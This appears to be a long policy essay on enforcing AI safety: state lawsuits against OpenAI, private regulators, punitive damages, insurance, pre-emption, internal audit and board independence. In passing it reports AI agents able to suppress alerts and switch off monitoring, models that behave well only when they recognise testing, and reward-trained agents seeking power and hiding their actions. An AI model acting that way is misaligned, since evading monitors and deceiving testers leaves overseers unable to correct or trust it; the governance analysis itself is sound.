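Bonta's office has also struggled to get information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted messages describing a few incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has not answered the office's detailed questions. A lawsuit helps because a judge can order the company to produce documents and its employees to testify.

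For now, some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI research from November showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Lawyers for other developers may now advise them to publish less. A legislature could limit this effect, much as federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. But protecting too much would let a company hide evidence of misconduct by calling it safety research.

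Attorneys general are independent of the companies they sue, but not of their states' economies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought his suit even though the state benefits financially from the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

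Other states are asking for more. Fifteen of them jointly demanded information from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users, and the state's attorney general's office also accuses OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and profit ahead of safety.

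In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. After the filing, Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued in October to stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

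If a judge granted Florida's request, OpenAI would need something close to a licence to train, under conditions no legislature had written. One state court would also decide for users everywhere. The case for giving such decisions to an agency is strongest here, because an agency can consult widely, set the same conditions for every developer and adjust them as the technology changes.

### Private regulators that compete for customers

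Government could get expertise without hiring all the experts itself. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. The government would first decide what result it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and then license companies that showed they could achieve it. Each developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed company of its choice.

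The private regulator would write the detailed requirements, inspect the developer and deal with violations. The government would check whether each regulator was achieving the required result, and could suspend or withdraw its licence if it wasn't. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, because a regulator that found a cheaper way to make AI safe would win customers. Private companies can also pay AI specialists more than a government department can.

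A private regulator designs the rules as well as checking that companies follow them, unlike an ordinary auditor, who checks a company against somebody else's rules. Britain already has a version of this system for lawyers, in which several professional bodies regulate their members and the Legal Services Board oversees those bodies.

Regulators may compete by being lenient, because they know that a developer in a hurry wants a regulator that asks few questions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments. Many investments with the highest rating turned out to be nearly worthless.

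Hadfield and Clark answer that government supervision sets a floor, since a regulator whose clients cause too many accidents will lose its licence. That works for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count, but catastrophes are too rare. As an invented example, suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per developer per year, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100. If the lax regulator has five clients, it still has about a 78% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. A careful regulator that has five clients and meets the government's limit has about a 98% chance. Officials who looked only at results would probably see no difference between the two.

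They would need other measures, such as near misses or surprise tests by a second team. They could also assign regulators to developers, as a publicly run fund could assign auditors. That would reduce the competition that is supposed to improve methods, but with so few clients, the pressure on regulators to be lenient seems the greater danger.

Legislators have drafted narrower versions. California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General license private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would receive extra protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The Great American AI Act would instead make verification compulsory for large developers.

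Like any liability shield offered in return for an audit, the one in SB 813 will lead developers to look for the easiest verifier that qualifies. Compulsory verification removes the need for a shield. But under the federal draft developers would still choose their own verifiers, so much would depend on whether officials were prepared to withdraw licences.

### Private lawsuits

Nonprofits are already trying to enforce safety through the courts. On 12 November, four days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their current best (Athrappully 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

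To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from AI, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may meet this requirement. Persuading a judge to halt development across an entire industry because of what its leaders have said about future risks will be much harder.

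#### Tort law and near misses

Most private suits come after an injury, under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a February mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In an ordinary negligence case, the victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In California, a developer can't escape liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously.

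Under tort law, a developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use its own knowledge to find the cheapest effective precautions, so a regulator does not have to work out which ones to require. This only works if the developer can pay for the damage, which no company could do after a catastrophe.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes getting around that limit by having courts award punitive damages (money beyond what compensates the victim) when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money and people could still sue.

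A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Let *r* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, *H* the damage if it does, and *s* the chance that the same flaw causes a smaller accident that ends in a lawsuit. To make the developer take the whole risk into account, the punitive award *D* must satisfy:

*s* × *D* = *r* × *H*, so *D* = (*r* × *H*) / *s*

In the earlier example, a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the chance of a smaller accident is 20%, the award for that accident should be $50 billion, which the company could pay. The company would now be willing to spend $500 million on a safeguard that removed the flaw.

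If the chance of a smaller accident is only 5%, the award would have to be $200 billion, twice what the company is worth. The threat would still be useful, because a 5% chance of losing all $100 billion costs the company $5 billion on average, ten times the price of the safeguard. But if the flaw would never cause a smaller accident first, nobody could sue in time, and Weil accepts that liability alone cannot deal with such risks.

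Weil's proposal would require changes to the law. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would allow them without either. He would also make developers strictly liable for the most dangerous AI work, meaning they would pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting.

The US Constitution is a bigger obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, although the jury may consider the danger to them when judging how bad the conduct was. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI and proved $5 million in damage (an invented figure), a punitive award of $50 billion would be 10,000 times the compensation, and an appeals court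 would almost certainly reduce it.

Someone also has to be able to estimate *r*. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and two juries could reach awards that differ by a factor of a thousand on similar facts. A legislature could reduce this problem by fixing a scale of damages for near misses. That would make the system predictable, but officials would again have to measure the danger.

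#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with a minimum level of coverage that rises with the harm a model could plausibly do. A developer that could not find an insurer could not deploy the model. Insurers would have a financial reason to inspect developers and charge more for poor safeguards. They could also act faster than a court, because they can raise premiums without proving that anyone broke a rule.

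But Athrappully reports that the nonprofits' suit cites a 10 November filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has as weak an incentive to prevent one as the developer does. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes.

Nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. In exchange, the law caps the industry's total liability. A shared fund might suit frontier AI, since each developer would have a reason to care about its competitors' safety. The cap is harder to defend because the public bears any losses above it, and the companies have no further reason to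 prevent them.

#### The dispute over liability shields

Congress has considered proposals both to limit and to expand lawsuits against AI developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish certain technical information. A Senate bill from later that year would treat AI systems as products and let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and individuals sue developers for harm, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

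Supporters of liability shields argue that juries are unpredictable and that developers cannot control everything people do with a general-purpose tool. They add that a small company might not survive even a lawsuit it wins. Opponents reply that a shield moves the cost of accidents to victims and removes a reason for developers to prevent them. They also argue that it blocks lawsuits that would make public internal documents no reporting law covers.

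Developers' better argument is the one about misuse, but negligence law already gives a careful company a defence. A broad shield would mostly help companies that could not prove they had been careful.

### Federal and state power over enforcement

In the United States, who may enforce these rules also depends on a dispute between the federal government and the states. A valid federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, conflicting state law. A president cannot do this by executive order alone, so the order of December 2025 threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, as well as setting up its litigation task force. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override those laws, according to CSIS.

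Congress has so far refused to pre-empt state AI laws. In 2025 it dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, then left a pre-emption clause out of the annual defence bill after 36 state attorneys general objected. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* describes both episodes, along with Bonta's objection to an attempt to pre-empt state laws through the federal communications regulator.

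On 12 June, the federal government used its existing export control powers to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CSIS reports. In late September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord that commits the companies to "robust internal controls", but compliance is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. California's governor had recently signed an order to speed up the state's oversight.

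One good reason for federal enforcement is that the federal government has classified intelligence and the country's main AI testing body. Another is that a single national rule would spare developers from conflicting court orders. Florida's request to stop OpenAI's training shows that one state's case could have effects far beyond that state. The argument for state enforcement is that states have acted while Congress has not. And if only federal officials could enforce the rules, an administration friendly to the industry could stop enforcement nationwide by doing nothing.

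Congress could set one national standard and let state attorneys general sue companies that break it, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. Developers would have a single set of duties, and more than one official could act on a breach. Pre-emption bills differ a good deal on whether they allow state enforcement and whether they preserve ordinary tort claims. A bill that replaced state safety laws but left the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law intact would not end California's case against OpenAI.

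The companies no longer seem to expect the federal government to settle the matter soon. Terms.Law (2026), a Californian lawyer's site, summarises reporting by Politico that Anthropic and OpenAI are both spending on lobbying and rival political committees to shape state laws instead of blocking them. Democrats, who have called for more regulation, won control of Congress in November. From January 2027, Congress is therefore less likely to override state laws without imposing real federal safety duties, although Trump can veto any bill he thinks goes too far.

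A free speech case could weaken the state laws whatever Congress does. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could reach far beyond training data. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain facts, but much stricter about laws that make them express opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate controversial content.

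CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) said in July that the appeals court's opinion was expected later in the year. A broad win for SpaceXAI would put published safety frameworks at risk in all three states, because a framework contains a company's judgements about danger as well as facts. Confidential reports to officials would probably be easier to defend. States would then depend much more on agencies and attorneys general, since journalists and outside researchers would have less to read.

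## Building oversight inside the company

An attorney general can subpoena only the records that a company's employees have made, and outside auditors usually see only part of what happens inside. Both rely on employees to notice problems, record them and report them to someone with the power to act. Researchers who study how developers should organise this work have taken most of their ideas from banks and other large companies. The group is small. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, wrote or co-wrote four of the main papers, and the non-profit SaferAI produced two more.

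### The three lines of defence

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk under a scheme called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could apply it.

| Line | Job | Who does it at an AI developer | Whom they report to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the models and manage the risks they create | Research leads and product managers, under a chief scientist or technology officer | Senior management and the board |
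| Second | Help the builders with risk, and challenge their work | Risk, legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Third | Test the work of both and tell the board what is wrong | Internal auditors | The board's audit committee |

The people who build a model are responsible for its risks because they are closest to those risks. Schuett advises against dividing the top job between several executives because that dilutes responsibility. Risk and compliance staff support the builders, for instance by writing test procedures or explaining a new law, and also check whether the builders' precautions work. Internal auditors take no part in developing or selling models, so they have less reason to defend how that work is done.

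Schuett's main worry is that a risk can end up with no team responsible for it. Security engineers might assume that the policy team is watching for a certain kind of misuse, while the policy team assumes that the engineers are. Assigning every risk to somebody, and having auditors look for unassigned ones, should expose some of these gaps.

The scheme is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research on internal audit alone is somewhat better. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but the sample was small and the result reflects only what managers believed. Banks and other companies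 that used the scheme have still had scandals, although they may have applied it badly. The case for using it in AI therefore rests mostly on how plausible its reasoning is.

### Following one finding to the board

Suppose an engineer discovers, three weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into a well-defended company network if given ten hours. The model has passed the standard safety test, which allows one hour.

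The engineer tells the research lead, who is responsible for both the model's risks and its launch date. The lead can suppress the finding without lying, by deciding that ten hours is unrealistic and leaving the result out of the test report. Critics of the three lines model have long pointed out that people who must choose between profit and caution usually have incentives to choose profit.

If the lead does pass the result on, the risk team should ask whether real attackers would let the model run that long and whether the safeguards would still hold. But the team may lack the skill to challenge the lead's answers, or work so closely with the product staff that it becomes as willing to take risks as they are. It may also not realise that it sees only what the builders choose to show it. Access to the raw test records would help the team see what the builders left out.

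The chief risk officer then takes the finding to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Each manager who passes it on has a reason to make it sound better. "Breaks into a defended network in ten hours" could reach the directors as "some improvement in cyber skills under extended testing". The chief executive may also decide to accept the risk, and the directors can question that decision only if they hear about it.

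An internal auditor who compared the raw records with the test report would notice the missing result even if nobody had complained, and could take it straight to the directors. This works only if the auditor examines that model before launch, and people in other industries often complain that internal audit steps in too late. The directors must then understand the finding and be willing to delay a valuable product.

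### The case for internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines internal audit as a permanent unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. This is narrower than how people often use the term, which is for any check by a company's own staff. The head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust the risk estimates that the chief risk officer gives them.

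Directors need help from internal audit because most of them work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett cites OpenAI as a cautionary example. In November 2023, its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information. Schuett concedes that nobody can say what an internal audit unit would have changed.

Such a unit could begin by examining the company's model tests, which can mislead. The company may not have tested for a dangerous ability, or its laboratory results may be a poor guide to how people will use the model. The researchers who ran the tests may have built the model and want to release it. In future, a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Auditors could compare the company's list of tests with those of other developers, sit in on discussions of the results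 and question convenient interpretations. They could also hire outside hackers to test the company's security.

Auditors could also check whether the company keeps to its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so staff would be under pressure to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview people and read documents to learn how staff had reached that conclusion.

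Schuett also suggests internal audit as a contact for whistleblowers, although this isn't one of its usual roles. An employee might trust auditors more than managers, and could show them secrets that would be dangerous to publish.

Outside auditors can do some of this work, but they know the company less well and usually examine it at a single point in time. Schuett wants developers to have both internal and outside auditors, and to coordinate them so that the directors don't receive reports that use different terms and leave the same gaps.

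#### What internal audit cannot do

Schuett first acknowledges that researchers may find auditors annoying or fear that they will expose mistakes, and that an audit can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of the methods, and that fixing those flaws might have added weeks or months.

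He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, citing Alphabet's loss of about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors were reacting to an embarrassing product, which is weak evidence that they would reward a company for delaying a good product because of a danger they could not see.

Senior managers can also capture the auditors. Even when the auditors report to the board, managers find informal ways to influence them, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle. It would help to let the board's committee hire and fire the head of audit and set their pay, but the auditors would still work alongside the people they judge. This is one reason to keep outside auditors as well.

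The remaining problem is that internal audit faces the same shortage of qualified people and settled methods as outside audit. Companies could train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends some of each. A poor auditor may do harm by falsely reassuring the directors.

#### Why a company might set one up

Schuett found no public information suggesting that any frontier developer had an internal audit unit of this kind. He doubts that enough companies will create one voluntarily and thinks the law may eventually have to require it. Banking rules already require such a unit, but the EU's AI Act does not.

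Stock exchange rules may be the first to require internal audit at a frontier AI developer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have internal audit. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

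However, an audit unit that a company creates for its stock listing may not examine AI safety. Internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and Schuett noted in 2022 that audit teams at big technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. The directors would have to add model tests and safety promises to the audit plan.

### Chief risk officers and board committees

Campos and colleagues, all but one of them at SaferAI, propose the rest of the structure, drawing on industries such as finance and aviation. Each risk should have an owner, a named senior manager responsible for keeping it within limits. A committee of senior managers should make the main decisions under written rules about when to go ahead and when to stop, and urgent problems should have a quick route to the committee.

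The chief risk officer runs this process but should not own any of the risks. If the same person decided whether to release a model and judged whether that decision was sound, a launch deadline could distort both the decision and the judgment. A central team supports the chief risk officer by tracking risks, questioning managers' reasoning and preparing information for the board.

Campos and colleagues also want developers to keep a risk register, a continuously updated list of each risk, its owner, its current level and the precautions against it. An auditor could use the register to find a risk with no owner, or a precaution that is listed but not in place.

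Campos and colleagues put a board committee for audit or risk at the top of the company's oversight structure. American law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 2002, and banks often have a separate risk committee. A separate risk committee seems worth the trouble for an AI developer, because directors who are good at examining accounts may not know what to ask about a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. But the committee can act only on the information it receives, so it needs reports from a chief risk officer and an internal audit unit to be of much use.

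### Ethics boards

Some companies have added an ethics board, a group that promotes ethical conduct but is separate from the board of directors. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out five choices in designing one: its responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources.

An ethics board's responsibilities could range from advising directors on business strategy to reviewing each new model before release. Such a review could have a large effect, since release is one of a company's last chances to prevent harm, but the effect depends heavily on whether the board can block or delay a model. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, though about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's Aether Committee only advises management.

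An advisory board can do little when managers ignore it. In 2022 Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans to put Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. An ethics board can also fail because of who is on it. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it because people objected to some of the members it had chosen.

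An ethics board can be part of the company or a separate organisation under contract to it. A separate board should find it easier to resist managers, but it may have to negotiate for information that an internal one could request.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect an ethics board to add little to the review of risk management if a company already has internal audit, but think it might add a great deal if the company doesn't. They warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch mistakes. Board members often work part-time and may not know how to test a company's controls. For a developer with neither, a full-time audit unit looks like the better first investment.

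### What experts wanted in 2023

In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. They published the results as *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). The survey listed 50 practices, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each one. Agreement reached 98% for assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities and commissioning outside audits of models.

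Respondents from AI companies agreed more strongly than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. This suggests that companies employed people who already supported these measures. But the researchers chose whom to invite, and respondents could agree with a statement without having to act on it. Corporate risk management may also have been new to the field. Asked about enterprise risk management, which means handling all of a company's risks through one system, 25.5% answered "I don't know", the highest share for any practice.

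### What companies had put in writing by 2025

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for SaferAI. They rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

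The median score for governance was 20%, from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. OpenAI scored 35% and Google DeepMind 12%. Very few companies described the features that the governance literature recommends:

| Feature | Companies that scored above 25% |
|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI (90%) and Naver (90%) |
| Risk committee of senior managers | G42 (90%) |
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic (75%) |
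| Central risk team | NVIDIA (50%) |
| Internal audit | Microsoft (50%) |
| Oversight body besides the board of directors | Anthropic (75%) |

Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero on internal audit. No company described more than two of the features in the table well enough to score above 25%. Yet a framework that matched the best score on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, much higher than in the other three areas. Companies could mostly copy each other to improve governance, but they seem to lack some of the methods for measuring AI risks.

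Even the high scores need some qualification. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy and also helps approve training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them, two jobs that Campos and colleagues want to keep separate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's framework allows the company's leaders to decide without the group.

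Google DeepMind's framework became less informative during the study. An earlier version named three internal councils with a role in governance. Its replacement mentions only the "appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell from it who is responsible.

The scores are based on companies' documents, which may not match their conduct. According to Schuett, Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, seems to have an internal audit function, but Google DeepMind scored only 10% on that item because its framework barely mentions one. Companies can also promise more in their documents than they do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them.

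SaferAI also has a stake in the standard. The criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and the study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write the document that SaferAI then scored. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers more of what companies do, ranks Google DeepMind above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead.

The scores are also dated, and are best read as a record of what companies had promised by the end of 2025. They cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, after the scoring had closed, according to a later version of the paper.

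### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

A company can reorganise its risk staff far faster than a regulator or a rating organisation can assess them. OpenAI's preparedness team worked out whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026) also reported, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, that one executive would lead both.

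In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, in what the company called streamlining (summarised in Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, had moved to work on the risks of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

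An OpenAI spokesperson denied the central claim, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

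The two sides agree that OpenAI gave different risks to different senior people, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. That question matters most for risks that span more than one specialty. The attack on Hugging Face involved both the models' hacking skill and a failure of containment, so a cyber specialist and a specialist in self-improving AI might each have seen only part of the problem. The team's name doesn't matter if Jain's staff consider such risks as a whole, but if nobody does, OpenAI has created the kind of gap that the three lines are supposed to prevent.

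Either way, the specialists are now research leaders in a company that has put research and safety under one executive. A good argument for that arrangement is that people who work beside the builders learn about problems early and can influence a model's design, while a separate safety team may not hear about a model until little can change. But someone who shares the builders' goals and boss will find it harder to tell them to stop, so the company also needs people outside that reporting line who can do so.

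OpenAI has closed other safety teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam had also left by August. Adnkronos also lists two teams that OpenAI dissolved earlier, Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

A board could guard against hasty changes by requiring its risk committee's approval before managers merge, move or close a team that assesses catastrophic risks. Internal auditors could then check that every duty on the old team's list had a new owner with enough time and authority for it. The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues scored described a board committee that could demand such a check, but no internal audit unit to carry it out.

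## Testing whether a lab's oversight body is independent of its leadership

A board committee can make managers explain why they merged a safety team or brought a release forward, but only if its members are willing to annoy them. Having members who don't work for the company is a weak standard for calling an oversight body independent, though companies often use it. An outsider may owe their seat to the chief executive, hear only what executives choose to tell them, or own shares that would lose value if they delayed a product.

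### Seven questions

A stricter test asks seven questions about the body:

1. Who appoints and removes its members? A chief executive who can replace them has little need to persuade them.
2. What can it block? Managers can ignore advice, but not a veto over a release.
3. What information reaches it without passing through management? Members who read only the executives' summary can't tell what the executives left out.
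4. Does it have its own staff and budget? Part-time members cannot rerun a safety test or search thousands of records themselves.
5. What do its members stand to gain financially? A member who owns shares may lose money by delaying a valuable model.
6. Who can change the rules? A veto offers little protection if the company can abolish it when it becomes inconvenient.
7. Has the body ever used its power?

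An oversight body that does well on several of these questions may still lack independence if it does badly on one. For example, a committee that has a veto but no independent source of information may approve a dangerous model in good faith.

An oversight body that has never stopped a release may be too weak to do so, or staff may be fixing problems before they ask for its approval. The best evidence of its independence comes from a dispute that both the body and the company's leaders wanted to win.

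### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI had such a dispute in 2023. Its nonprofit board controlled the company's for-profit arm and had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Microsoft, the main investor, had no seat on the board, and on paper no investor could overrule the directors. In November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying they had lost confidence in him.

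Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Microsoft, venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable OpenAI shares, had campaigned for his return. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

The directors had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but they couldn't run the company without its engineers. Anyone applying the test should therefore also ask who could force the body to reverse a decision, including employees. Employees may care about safety, but if much of their wealth is in the company's shares, they also have a reason to side with investors.

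The directors also seem to have had poor information. Former board members have since testified that Altman misled them. Investigators working for the board might have gathered evidence to show employees before it announced the dismissal, although employees with so much money at stake might have rebelled anyway.

### The Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI announced the committee that now oversees its safety work in May 2024, Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four members (OpenAI, 2024). This was a conflict of interest, because he was helping to judge his own company's safety. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

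OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee would become an independent body chaired by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee that year.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft. Its control comes from its right to appoint every director, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake. A scholar of nonprofit accountability therefore overstates the loss when arguing, in an article in Mint, that the Foundation has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

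The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, but it also oversees the company. Under an agreement with California's Attorney General, it can "require mitigation measures", which could include halting a release. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. But Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee can "request delays" until the company takes certain precautions. That would be a weaker power in a dispute, because a company can refuse a request.

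The committee is less independent in its appointments. By early 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people supervised the company and ran it. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman selected the current board.

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter would sit only on the Foundation's board but could attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it received about safety decisions. The committee's other three members also sat on the company's board. Under the agreement, that board must consider only OpenAI's mission when it decides on safety and security, which should reduce their conflict of interest. But a director who has just approved a plan to sell a new model may still find it awkward to block the model's release.

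Managers normally write the board papers that Kolter has a right to see, so the papers don't give him an independent source of information. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He thought the new commitments could matter a great deal or could "just be the words on paper".

Directors' financial interests are probably a smaller problem, because directors of a tax-exempt nonprofit may not take a share of its earnings. They could still benefit from OpenAI's success in ways this rule doesn't cover.

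OpenAI can change its safety framework more freely than the October 2025 agreement, which it would have to go back to the attorneys general to change. Fried would not be surprised if it did go back to them, if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. In August 2026 the company was rewriting the safety framework after a new model, GPT-6 Astra, came close to the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The rewrite came with costly new monitoring, so it may well have made the rules stricter, but a committee's veto protects the public less if managers can change the standard just before the committee applies it.

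### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for a time.

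Christiano (2026) gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, posted on 9 September. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that companies may soon have AI systems that can do all of their AI research. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, so progress could accelerate very quickly. Developers also train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done. Christiano thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical.

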